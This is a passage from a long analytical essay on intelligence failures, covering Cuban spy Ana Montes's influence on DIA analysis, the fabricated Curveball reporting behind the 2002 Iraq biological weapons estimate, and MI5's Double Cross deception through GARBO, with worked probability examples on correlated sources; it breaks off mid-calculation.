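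The article criticizes the Inspector General for responding to this failure by recommending more polygraphs. The recommendation rested partly on deterrence, since four other American spies had feared the test enough that they would not have applied for jobs requiring it. That argument is reasonable for most applicants but weaker for one whom a foreign service has already trained.

### Influence inside and outside the DIA

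Montes worked on El Salvador and then Nicaragua before taking over the Cuba portfolio in February 1993. By the time of her arrest, her rank was roughly equal to a colonel's, according to *New revelations about Cuban spy Ana Montes* (Latell, 2014). Many Pentagon officials called her "Ms. Cuba", and managers gave her their hardest problems.

Montes wrote assessments, briefed congressional leaders and represented the DIA in meetings with other agencies. She also helped draft the national directives on what to seek from human sources on Cuba, so she could influence which questions collectors asked as well as how analysts interpreted the answers.

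During the 1990s she received one of the highest awards in US intelligence. John Deutch, who had strongly criticized the CIA officers in the Ames case, signed the certificate, which praised her for strengthening "a collegial strategy among analysts" who worked on Cuba. In 2000 she won a fellowship at the National Intelligence Council, which advises policymakers on behalf of all the agencies, but a freeze on outside postings kept her at the DIA.

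### The colleague's warning

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two small aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Florida exile group that had dropped leaflets on Havana. The day before, Montes had arranged for government officials to debrief members of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had just taken retired American officers to Cuba. About a day after the attack, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame.

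One of Montes's colleagues suspected that Cuban intelligence had arranged these events to sway American opinion, and that she had helped. He had also heard that she took a phone call while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, became agitated and left early. Montes said she had gone home because she was exhausted.

He reported his concerns in April 1996, but a DIA investigator did not interview her until 13 November. She first thought it was a routine security interview and relaxed when she learned it was about the shoot-down. Other officials confirmed what she said about the debriefing, and the investigator could not substantiate the allegation. The investigator had established that she told the truth about one meeting, which a spy could easily do. A regular review of her clearance also found nothing, and in 1997 she gained access to further secret programmes.

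The Washington Times (2003) says she was first suspected in 1994 and discovered in late 1999. The Inspector General's later dates are more convincing because they come with a detailed record of who reported what.

By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in American intelligence. Investigators initially thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA, much as they had in the search that ended with Hanssen. They knew the agent had travelled to Guantanamo, the US naval base in Cuba, and they had an unexplained reference to "safe". FBI officials had no reason to connect that word with SAFE, a classified message system used by DIA analysts.

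DIA investigators heard about these clues in the autumn of 2000. The one who had interviewed Montes in 1996 remembered her, and her travel vouchers confirmed a visit to Guantanamo. By the DIA's account, they gave the FBI her name the same day. The FBI rejected the idea and changed its mind only after several contentious meetings. The 1996 report had been too weak to prove anything, but because of it, an investigator already knew of Montes and could connect the later evidence to her.

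Hanssen was still working for the FBI during much of this search. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that when investigators questioned him after his arrest, he denied telling the Russians about it.

The FBI wanted to watch Montes for longer, in case she led it to other Cuban agents. After the attacks of 11 September, the DIA's director refused to wait, because Montes was about to join a team assessing bomb damage in Afghanistan. The FBI arrested her on a charge of conspiracy to commit espionage. She pleaded guilty in March 2002, and a court sentenced her to 25 years in prison that October. The charge concerned the information she had passed to Cuba, so the court did not have to decide whether her assessments were honest.

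### The 1998 report on the Cuban threat

The dispute over her analysis centres on a report the Pentagon sent to Congress in 1998. Montes helped draft it for the DIA, which coordinated it with the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the National Security Agency and the military's Southern Command. The agencies concluded that Cuba posed no significant military threat to the United States or the region. William Cohen, the Secretary of Defense, added a letter saying he remained concerned about some matters, including Cuba's potential to produce biological agents.

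John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, attacked the report in a speech in May 2002. He said it was unbalanced and underplayed the threat, and he cited Cuban espionage, including Montes's part in the drafting, as a major reason. The Washington Times also wrote that she "was able to influence U.S. policy". Her position supports that claim, but it doesn't show that she changed the judgment in this report.

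However, several agencies shared the report's conclusion, and it had an obvious basis. Cuba had lost Soviet military and economic support after 1991, and its forces had shrunk badly. General Charles Wilhelm, who commanded US forces in the region, said publicly at the time that Cuba's military could not operate beyond the island.

The other agencies' agreement is good evidence, but it is not fully independent. Montes attended their meetings and had won an award for bringing Cuba analysts together, so some of her views may have reached them before they saw the draft. But they do not seem to have been in awe of her. The Inspector General found that analysts and managers outside the Defense Department rated her less highly than her superiors did, and colleagues sometimes found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America.

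The report's defenders have the better case on conventional forces, because satellites and intercepted messages can show whether aircraft fly and ships leave port, and Montes controlled neither. Biological weapons are much harder to observe, since a laboratory that makes vaccines may look like one that makes weapons, so a slanted analyst could have distorted that assessment more easily. But by 2004, three years after Montes's arrest, US intelligence had become less certain that Cuba had an active biological weapons effort, so her removal did not produce a lasting consensus that the threat was greater.

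### Telling slanted analysis from honest analysis

An analyst who wants to protect Cuba and one who has weighed the evidence fairly can both write that Cuba is not a significant military threat. If the statement is true, checking it against the facts will not show which kind of analyst wrote it.

Montes's own beliefs make the problem harder. She told her interrogators that she did not consider Cuba an enemy of the United States or even a threat to it, so she could have written the reassuring sentence sincerely, without instructions from Havana. She also maintained that the Cubans did not control her and that she tried very hard to write only what the available intelligence could support.

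This last claim is self-serving but plausible. Careless or obviously slanted work would have drawn attention to her political views and put her access at risk. Philby gave good advice in the hunt for Maclean, and Montes had similar reasons to be a good analyst most of the time. But an assessment can be unfair even if intelligence supports every sentence. She could choose what to leave out and how confident to sound, and she could have demanded more proof for bad news than for good.

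A reviewer would therefore learn more from the close calls than from the obvious ones, and more from many judgments than from one. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that on close questions a neutral analyst chooses the more reassuring answer 50% of the time, while an analyst who favours Cuba does so 80% of the time. One reassuring answer is only 1.6 times as likely to come from the second analyst (0.8 ÷ 0.5). If ten unrelated questions all receive reassuring answers, the ratio is

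1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110.

That would be strong evidence of a lean towards Cuba. But a loyal analyst who sincerely thought Cuba harmless might also choose the reassuring answer 80% of the time. The ten answers would show the direction of a bias but not its cause, so they could not distinguish her from a spy. A spy could also avoid the pattern by slanting only the one or two judgments that mattered most to her.

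Montes could also have distorted American analysis without slanting her own assessments. Cuba had run double agents against US intelligence from 1978 to 1987, and Montes could tell Cuba which false stories Washington believed, as Ames had done for Moscow. *Cuban Spy Damage* (Gertz, 2006) reported that the government's classified damage assessment found she had provided such feedback. The DIA also complained that the Inspector General's draft neglected the importance of deception in her case. If she did provide this feedback, an honest analyst in another agency could have reached a false conclusion partly because of her, without reading anything she wrote.

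### Reviewing her past work

In April 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence ordered a damage assessment covering 1985 to 2001. Montes's plea agreement required her to answer questions and take further polygraphs, and officials debriefed her repeatedly until mid-2004. The assessment team finished its report in January 2005, and it remains classified. Its terms of reference concentrated on which secrets she had put at risk rather than on which past judgments about Cuba still stood. The Inspector General's published review makes no finding on whether she slanted those judgments.

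To answer that second question, reviewers would have to reconstruct what she had in front of her each time she wrote. They would need the raw reports she used and those she ignored, her drafts, and any objections from other agencies. Analysts who had not worked with her could then assess the same material without seeing her conclusions. But the Inspector General's investigators found that many older papers were gone, including memoranda, informal notes and records of meetings.

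The team that assessed the damage from Ames could start by pulling about 900 reports and examining the sources behind them. Montes's influence was harder to trace because much of it was in briefings, conversations and documents that other people signed. Anyone re-examining work shaped by an AI would face the same problem. Withdrawing everything Montes had touched would have meant discarding much accurate analysis, very probably including the judgment that Cuba's armed forces were weak.

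## Curveball and the estimate on Iraq's biological weapons

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, not an insider. Only one American official met him before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. Collectors, analysts and policymakers still all relied on his story of mobile biological weapons factories, and most of them thought checking him was someone else's job.

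Two official inquiries reconstructed how this happened. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, with long passages blacked out. The WMD Commission, often called Silberman-Robb after its chairmen, reported in March 2005. It could read the president's daily briefs on Iraqi weapons, which the White House had refused to show the senators.

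### From Munich to Washington

Janabi reached Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007). His mandatory asylum interviews soon interested the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. He claimed to be a chemical engineer who had helped design mobile plants for making biological agents, which he said Iraq had built to evade United Nations inspectors. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, he said that Iraq had built seven units and started production in three, and he named six places where they could be found. He also described a 1998 accident that he said had killed 12 workers.

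People who handled the case later disagreed about how much Curveball had claimed to know firsthand. Five senior BND officials told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that he never said he had produced germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with his account of the accident, since the WMD Commission records that he claimed to have been at the site during a production run. In December 2003 the DIA told the Senate committee that he had never claimed his project produced biological agents, but it withdrew the statement a month later. The statement's author, the DIA officer chiefly responsible for collecting Curveball's reports, said he had misread some of them in his haste.

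The reports had also passed through several languages. Curveball spoke English and Arabic, the BND recorded what he said in German, and the DIA translated that back into English. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that this had caused some misunderstandings. The CIA could not check his actual words because the BND refused to hand over the transcripts.

The BND also refused to let Americans question Curveball. It said he would not talk to them, and several times it said he spoke no English. In May 2000 it made one exception, for a Defense Department specialist working with the CIA. He wanted to test whether Curveball had ever been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The test was inconclusive, but the specialist found that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a bad hangover. He also thought the German case officer had "fallen in love with his asset",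 the weakness that a former MI6 officer had described to Davies.

Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service sent almost 100 of Curveball's reports to other American agencies without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit", and that if analysts believed the information, the source was validated. When the CIA raised the lack of vetting in February 2003, a division chief at the service wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable.

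The Americans may have assumed that the Germans had checked Curveball's reporting. At a meeting hosted by a foreign service in 2001, all the participating services judged the core of it reliable. But the BND never managed to verify the reporting, and in January 2003 it would not vouch for it.

### What the analysts could check

The main CIA analysts on the subject worked in WINPAC, the agency's centre for weapons intelligence. In early 2000 they compared Curveball's story with older reports and satellite photographs and found it plausible, because it was technically detailed and there were buildings where he said there would be. They took the buildings as corroboration, although he could have known where they stood without knowing what happened inside. When the analysts reviewed the photographs, they found no sign of the mobile plants.

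Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf, but a photograph showed a six-foot wall across their route. Two foreign intelligence services pointed this out in 2001. The American analysts set the problem aside because it did not fit the rest of his account, and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool satellites.

The DIA's own biological weapons analysts also had doubts, and wrote in an evaluation that inconsistencies compromised reports that might otherwise be very important. When Senate staff asked, the DIA officer who handled the reports could not remember the evaluation or whether anyone had raised its concerns with the Germans.

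The analysts had understandable reasons to believe Curveball. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's biological programme. They learned its real size only in 1995, when Iraq admitted making 30,165 litres of agent and loading some of it into bombs and missile warheads. Little new information arrived after UN inspectors left in 1998. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that American specialists also expected any modern germ-weapons programme to be mobile, which he called "a built-in bias".

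The expectation that Iraq had hidden laboratories became very hard to disprove. The CIA wrote in a memorandum for a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM [the UN inspectors] indicate they are well hidden". If analysts read a failed search as a sign of good hiding, no failed search could count as evidence that the laboratories did not exist.

### The wording of the estimate

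The National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, appeared in October 2002. Its language on biological weapons was much firmer than in earlier papers.

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" about the mobile plants. The estimate then stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, although the DIA's main run of reports from Curveball had ended a year earlier.

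The way officials assembled the estimate may help explain the change. A deputy national intelligence officer compiled the biological section from existing papers, including an unfinished estimate on germ weapons worldwide and material the CIA had prepared for Tenet's testimony. No agency seriously dissented. Because Curveball had shaped most of what the agencies wrote about mobile plants after 2000, the compiler could consult several documents and still rely on him alone.

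Readers of the estimate could not have worked this out. It attributed its claims about the mobile plants to multiple sources and described Curveball as "credible", though its drafters apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. As in the Ames affair, nobody warned readers about the source, but here the analysts believed him. The estimate did not mention that he was difficult to handle or that American intelligence had never had direct access to him.

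A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that the sentence about Iraq having biological weapons should have begun with "we assess". The State Department analyst said that without Curveball, one could honestly have written only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components for it.

### The sources who seemed to agree with him

Three other people had each supplied a single report on mobile facilities, and the agencies believed that these reports confirmed Curveball's account.

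| Source | What he reported | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Another Iraqi asylum seeker, through the DIA | June 2001: trailers for making biological weapons at an armaments factory | He took it back in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled the report |
| A defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group | March 2002: mobile laboratories for biological research | The DIA declared him unreliable in May 2002 but left the report in circulation |
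| A source whose details remain secret | Fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The WMD Commission found him problematic too |

Their stories overlapped less than the estimate implied. The INC defector described research laboratories, not production plants, and did not know exactly what research went on in them. The other asylum seeker said his trailers were inside partly underground buildings near Baghdad. When satellite images did not show the trailers there, analysts again assumed that Iraq was hiding them.

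The INC defector's claims should not have been in the estimate. The group's Washington representatives had brought him to the DIA in February 2002. The officer who questioned him thought that somebody had coached him and that he was embellishing, but the report called him "reliable" and mentioned that he had passed a polygraph. Both the CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator, and the DIA issued a notice to that effect in May.

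The DIA sent out that notice separately instead of attaching it to the original report. An analyst who later came across the report had to remember the notice and realise that it concerned the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using his information again. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, but he did not object because he had not realised where the material came from. An intelligence officer had also warned an assistant secretary in Powell's own department about the defector in July 2002.

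The sources may not have been independent either. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) reports a suggestion by the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg that the idea of mobile laboratories went back to 1998. That year, Scott Ritter, a UN inspector, told the INC's leader, Ahmed Chalabi, that he suspected Iraq had them. If so, the INC defector may have been repeating a Western suspicion to the people who already held it. This is conjecture, and it would not explain Curveball's claims, because the CIA looked for a link between him and the INC and found none.

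The best independent evidence was a pair of undated notes, handwritten on the letterhead of Iraq's military industries and found in late 1995. They suggested that Iraq had considered mobile fermentation in the mid-1990s, but they could not show that it had built anything.

A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed further support, stating that American contractors had replicated the design Curveball described and that "it works". According to FAS, Leitenberg later concluded that the contractors had apparently only made drawings, and that nobody had built a mock-up or produced any agent. Even a working copy would only have shown that such a plant was possible.

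### Doubts inside the CIA

Warnings about Curveball began well before the estimate. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that he sometimes behaved like a typical fabricator. CIA biological weapons analysts saw these messages and remained confident in him. The Senate committee found that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from many analysts outside the agency, so their agreement with the estimate was weaker evidence than it appeared.

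The most serious warning came in the autumn of 2002, when Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a BND representative over lunch in Washington whether Americans could talk to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German said it would be a waste of time because Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be "a fabricator", and added that the BND would deny all this in public. Prados notes that the representative did deny it years later, saying he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that milder warning was a good reason not to state with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

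Drumheller passed the remarks on but at first thought they were "no big deal". He assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence and could not imagine that so much depended on this one man.

On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the question. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate and that another source supported them. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* quotes an account of one such argument, in which an analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. The operations officer shouted back that Curveball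 had got them from the internet too.

The analyst won the argument with Henoch. The assistant regarded her as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. His summary of the meeting listed the reasons for believing Curveball and played down Henoch's objections, though it mentioned that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of Curveball. The analyst knew the reports better than anyone in the room, but WINPAC had already used them in the estimate, and Prados thinks this gave WINPAC a stake in Curveball being right.

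Henoch said that she and Drumheller then went to James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, who told her that judging Curveball was a matter for the analysts. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but agreed that this would have been his view. The DIA's collectors had said the same. Pavitt and the collectors had therefore left the question of Curveball's honesty to analysts who had never met him and could only judge whether his story made sense.

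In a letter on 20 December, the BND again refused access but agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source. Tenet later wrote that he never saw the letter and had heard only that the BND had cleared the material. That permission could easily be mistaken for an endorsement. The CIA's Berlin station tried to correct that impression on 27 January 2003. It reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it.

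### Powell's speech and the disputed warnings

President Bush used the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January, attributing it to "three Iraqi defectors". Powell, the secretary of state, was due to present the evidence to the UN Security Council on 5 February, and he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove anything doubtful. But they had to rely on the agency to tell them which items were doubtful, and it did not warn them about Curveball's claims.

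Drumheller said he crossed the Curveball passages out of a draft and then warned McLaughlin in person that the source was probably a fabricator. He remembered McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin said he remembered no such meeting and that it was inconceivable he would have let the material through after such a warning. Tenet called Drumheller the night before the speech to get another service's phone number. Drumheller said he mentioned problems with the German reporting on that call, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet insisted that they had not discussed Curveball.

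Drumheller's version of the McLaughlin conversation has some independent support. Henoch and Pavitt recalled Drumheller telling them about it around that time, although McLaughlin's calendar shows no meeting. McLaughlin did remember asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and getting strong assurances, which suggests he knew there was some reason to ask. The WMD Commission was confident that doubts had reached him in some form but was less sure that he had heard them in full. It noticed that the criticism became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. Drumheller's account of his call with Tenet, which no one else heard, has less support.

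On 4 February the Defense Department specialist who had met Curveball read the draft speech and emailed a CIA official to object to using Curveball as the "backbone" of the claim about mobile plants. The next day Powell told the Security Council that other sources had "corroborated" an eyewitness's account. Neither inquiry found evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts or informed him that one of those other sources was a known fabricator.

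### The retreat

In April and May 2003 coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq that looked like the plants Curveball had described. When officials showed him photographs, he said some of the parts were similar, so he helped to confirm his own story. The CIA and the DIA published a paper presenting the trailers as germ-weapons plants. Within days the State Department's intelligence bureau objected, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

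Investigators could now question people in Iraq about Curveball's account, which nobody had been able to do before the war. None of the people he had named as designers of the plants knew who he was. His former superiors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun there. Relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the fatal accident, and travel records later confirmed it. By the end of October 2003 the WINPAC analysts on the investigation believed that his reporting was "all false".

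The CIA did not recall Curveball's reports until May 2004, after its officers had finally questioned him themselves and he could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported that the agency had forced out the analysts who argued that it should admit its mistake. The CIA's Inspector General attributed the delay to managers who wanted the search in Iraq to finish and were still seeking access to Curveball, and to strong disagreement among their analysts. Both explanations could be true, since a manager who hopes a story will hold up has a reason to wait for another check.

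The agencies could not conduct the Baghdad interviews before the invasion, so they could not have exposed Curveball as completely in 2002. But the photographs already showed the wall, and Washington could have pressed Berlin much harder for a meeting with him.

### The admission of 2011

In February 2011 Janabi told the Guardian that he had made the story up. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," RFE/RL quoted him as saying, and he said he was proud of it. DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report* adds that the BND had once confronted him with a denial from his former boss. Janabi said that he went back on his story but the BND continued to take him seriously. He repeated the confession to the BBC in 2012, as RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012) reported. According to The Week's *Exposed*, the Germans paid him as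 an informant for several years, and he and his family became German citizens in 2008.

Janabi's admission added little to what investigators had established about his claims. It is also weak evidence of his motive, because he was a proven liar who wanted the credit for bringing down a dictator. The CIA had supposed that he lied to win permanent asylum, but Logan (2011), in *Ein Haus der Lüge*, notes that Janabi denied any connection. Henoch observed that Janabi talked less once he could stay in Germany, which fits the CIA's explanation better than Janabi's own, though he may well have wanted both asylum and the dictator's fall.

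### Whether the war depended on him

Drogin subtitled his book on the case *Spies, Lies, and the Con Man Who Caused a War*. *Six Questions for Bob Drogin on Curveball and the Iraq War* (Harper's, 2007) introduced the story as one that helped pave the way for the invasion. Prados considers Powell's speech the administration's most powerful public argument for war, and Curveball was the main source for the speech's section on biological weapons.

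Both inquiries support the narrower claim that Curveball was the main reason American intelligence moved from saying Iraq could have biological weapons to saying it had them. Even for that change, the WMD Commission mostly blamed the assumptions that made analysts so ready to believe him.

Two other alarming judgments in the estimate did not depend on Curveball. Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, chiefly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that were really for rockets. They also thought it was making chemical weapons again, largely because of trucks in satellite photographs. Both judgments were wrong, and many people would consider the nuclear one the most important in the estimate.

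Policymakers may also have influenced the analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the sudden change in the 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and every analyst it asked denied having changed a judgment under pressure. Analysts would be reluctant to admit this, but the dates partly support their denials. The agencies first raised their assessment of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before Bush took office, though this does not explain why the caveats disappeared two years later.

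Some critics think the intelligence hardly mattered. Kundnani (2011) argues that the United States had decided to go to war whether or not Iraq had the weapons, just as Germany had decided to oppose the war either way. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Overlooks Handling of Iraq Intelligence* (2004) argues that the agencies' mistakes did not excuse the administration for exaggerating the threat and abandoning UN inspections that were working.

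Neither the WMD Commission nor the Senate committee set out to explain why the president chose war, so their inquiries cannot settle how much Curveball affected that decision. The commission examined how the agencies had gone wrong, and the committee postponed the question of whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. Curveball probably mattered more to the public case for the war than to the decision. Without him, Powell would have had no eyewitness to the mobile factories, but he could still have taken the nuclear and chemical claims to the Security Council.

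## Agent networks secretly run by the enemy

American analysts gave too much weight to the informants who seemed to support Curveball. German intelligence made a similar mistake on a larger scale in the Second World War, when it relied on agents whom MI5 controlled through its Double Cross System. The most trusted of them, Juan Pujol (codenamed GARBO), had invented nearly everyone he claimed to have recruited. Cuba seems to have deceived the CIA in a similar way from the 1960s to the 1980s.

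*The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is the fullest insider's account of the British operation. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which according to Andrew coordinated the double agents' false information from January 1941. He wrote the book in 1945 as a secret report for MI5, when he had the British files but little evidence from the German side.

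### Pujol's imaginary agents

In 1941 Pujol told German intelligence officers in Madrid that he was a pro-Nazi Spanish official about to visit London. They taught him secret writing and asked him to build a network in Britain. He went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook, some reference books and a few magazines, according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*. One report claimed that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", a mistake his controllers evidently did not know Glasgow well enough to notice.

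Pujol reached London in April 1942, and MI5 paired him with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking officer. They expanded the network. MI5 gives 27 sub-agents, while Masterman describes 14 active agents, including Pujol, and 11 well-placed contacts. The network included a Venezuelan in Glasgow, a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh fascist in Swansea. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, others reported from North Africa and Canada.

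Harris and Pujol gave each agent a life story. The Venezuelan wrote in English, with his own secret ink, to an address in Lisbon, so the Germans in Madrid would have seen him as a separate witness. When the Germans asked about the Isle of Wight, MI5 told them that the Venezuelan's brother had slipped onto the island at great risk. A real agent could hardly have got there, but the Germans believed the story and thought more highly of the brother.

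Pujol also earned trust by sending accurate information too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of his agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 made sure that the letter containing this report was postmarked before the landings but arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and called his recent reports "magnificent". They later gave him a cipher that their own stations were using, and by August 1944 they had sent him about £20,000.

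The official history of British intelligence, which MI5 cites, judges that the Germans in Spain received so much information from Pujol's network that they stopped trying to send other agents to Britain. They therefore lost the chance to find someone who might contradict him.

One supplier of reports on Britain remained outside MI5's control. A man in Spain or Portugal, codenamed OSTRO, was inventing agents in England and sending their supposed reports to Berlin. The Twenty Committee worried that he might name the real invasion area by luck. It considered several schemes to get rid of him, but none succeeded.

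### Agreement before the landings

By 1944 the Allies could not hide that they would invade northern France. They planned to land in Normandy but wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further east, in the Pas de Calais, even after the landings had begun. To make this believable, they invented an army group in south-east England, known as FUSAG.

German staff officers would not trust an agent's guess about the target, so the agents sent them details they could use to work it out themselves. Pujol and a Polish officer codenamed BRUTUS reported which divisions were where. Another agent, TATE, obtained railway plans for moving FUSAG to its ports, supposedly from a clerk he had befriended in Kent. TREASURE, who spent weekends in Bristol, reported seeing hardly any troop movements in the south-west. MULLET said his insurance company was gathering data on the Pas de Calais for the government.

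A German analyst who compared these reports would have found several people, in different places and with different kinds of access, supporting the same conclusion. If he had also checked the reports against intercepted radio traffic or sightings of landing craft, he would have been comparing one part of the British deception with another, because the British were broadcasting false signals for the imaginary divisions and putting out dummy craft.

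Prisoners gave the Germans a better check on the agents' reports, but only on the true ones. The divisions that fought in France were real, and the agents had already identified them. Masterman explains that when prisoners confirmed those identifications, the Germans became more willing to believe what the same agents said about divisions still in England, many of which did not exist.

### The message of 9 June 1944

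On the night of the invasion, 5–6 June, Pujol had arranged to send Madrid an urgent message at three in the morning warning that troops were leaving Southampton. The warning would have come too late to help the defenders, and the German radio operator was not listening anyway. Pujol complained bitterly about this negligence, and German intelligence trusted him more once it realised what it had missed.

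Just after midnight on 9 June Pujol began a report that took two hours and two minutes to send. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* collects historians' comments on how strange this was. Terry Crowdy points out that British agents in occupied Europe had orders to transmit for less than five minutes, because direction-finding teams could locate them. Nobody in Madrid seems to have asked why the British had not found Pujol. David Kahn thinks the apparent danger convinced the Germans that the message was important.

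Kelly's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces the version of Pujol's message that Madrid passed to Berlin. In it, Pujol said he had met three of his agents, Donny, Dick and Dorick, in London the day before. All three were imaginary. He reported that large forces in the south-east and east of England had taken no part in the landings, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion and that the next attack would probably come in the Pas de Calais. He also said that Amy, another imaginary contact, had told him England held 75 divisions before the invasion. The true number was about 50.

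German intelligence officers in Madrid addressed the report to a senior officer in Berlin, probably General Alfred Jodl. The head of German intelligence in Berlin told them that Heinrich Himmler, the chief of the SS, appreciated the network's work. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, who commanded German forces in the west, thought one item about a British armoured division especially important. On 11 June Berlin told Madrid that events had "confirmed without exception" the network's reports of the past week. Masterman, who records these reactions, does not say how the reports were confirmed, but much of the evidence available to Berlin came from the same British planners.

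The British knew which stories German intelligence had believed because they were reading German ciphers. Ames later gave Moscow the same advantage, and Montes gave it to Havana.

### What the deception changed

Soon after the message arrived, the Germans ordered two armoured divisions towards the Pas de Calais and recalled an infantry division that had been due to move, presumably to Normandy. Accounts differ on how many troops they held back.

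| Account | Divisions in the Pas de Calais | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Masterman | About 7 that the Allies had expected to move towards Cherbourg | Two weeks |
| Newspaper reports of Jodl's view, cited by Masterman | 15 | Not stated |
| MI5 | 21, of which 2 were armoured | July and August |

These figures may count different things, since some of the divisions near Calais might have stayed there anyway.

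The official history suggests that those troops might have changed the outcome in Normandy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* states that double agents "clearly influenced" the German decision to wait. But Hitler had already thought the Pas de Calais was the most likely target. On 9 June, Field Marshal Rommel told the German Seventh Army that the high command expected a big landing further up the coast. A message that reached Berlin the same day can hardly have created that expectation, though months of false reports about FUSAG may have helped create it.

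David Kenyon, also quoted by Coldspur, warns that German military intelligence, the Abwehr, could believe an agent without influencing the high command. He describes the Abwehr as passing on scraps of information to justify its expenses. The reactions of Himmler and Rundstedt show that Pujol's reports reached the top, but not that they decided where the divisions went. Jodl reportedly said the troops were also protecting missile sites. The message probably strengthened a belief German commanders already held and helped it survive the Normandy landings. Masterman thought it pointless to ask whether the agents or the false radio traffic had contributed more.

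When no second invasion came, the Germans assumed the Allies had cancelled it because Normandy had gone so well. On 29 July Pujol learned that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. Another agent, BRONX, had warned of a landing in the Bay of Biscay with a coded telegram asking for £50 for her dentist. The landing never happened, but in March 1945 the Germans sent her a new list of dentist's fees to use in warning of the next invasion.

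Michael Howard, the historian of British wartime deception, attributes some of this trust to the Abwehr's officers in neutral capitals, who led comfortable lives and could justify their posts as long as they sent reports. An officer who exposed Pujol would have lost his best source. Masterman refused to blame the Germans' failure on stupidity, and wondered whether they had fooled the British in the same way.

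### The risk from German defectors

The British also risked a common-mode failure, because the exposure of one double agent could cast doubt on the rest. By early 1944 some Abwehr officers expected defeat and wanted to change sides. If one did, his former colleagues would assume that he had named Germany's agents in Britain and would expect MI5 to arrest them. If the agents kept transmitting, the Germans would know that the British controlled them.

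This nearly happened. ARTIST, an informant among the Germans in Lisbon, gave the British enough information to catch Pujol if he had been a real German spy. Harris was worried enough in February to recommend keeping Pujol out of the invasion plan. In early May the Germans lured ARTIST out of Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to shut down one group of agents, but the invasion came before ARTIST's captors worked out the rest. Defections still threatened the network after the landings, according to a catalogue entry at The National Archives, and Harris drew up contingency plans.

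### Why five sources can be worth less than three

An example with invented numbers shows how much a common controller can reduce the value of agreement among sources. Suppose an honest source affirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One affirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Five independent affirmations multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024.

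Now allow a 10% chance that one controller runs all five sources and makes them affirm the claim whether or not it is true. If the claim is true, the chance that all five affirm it is

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.395.

If it is false, the chance is

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.100.

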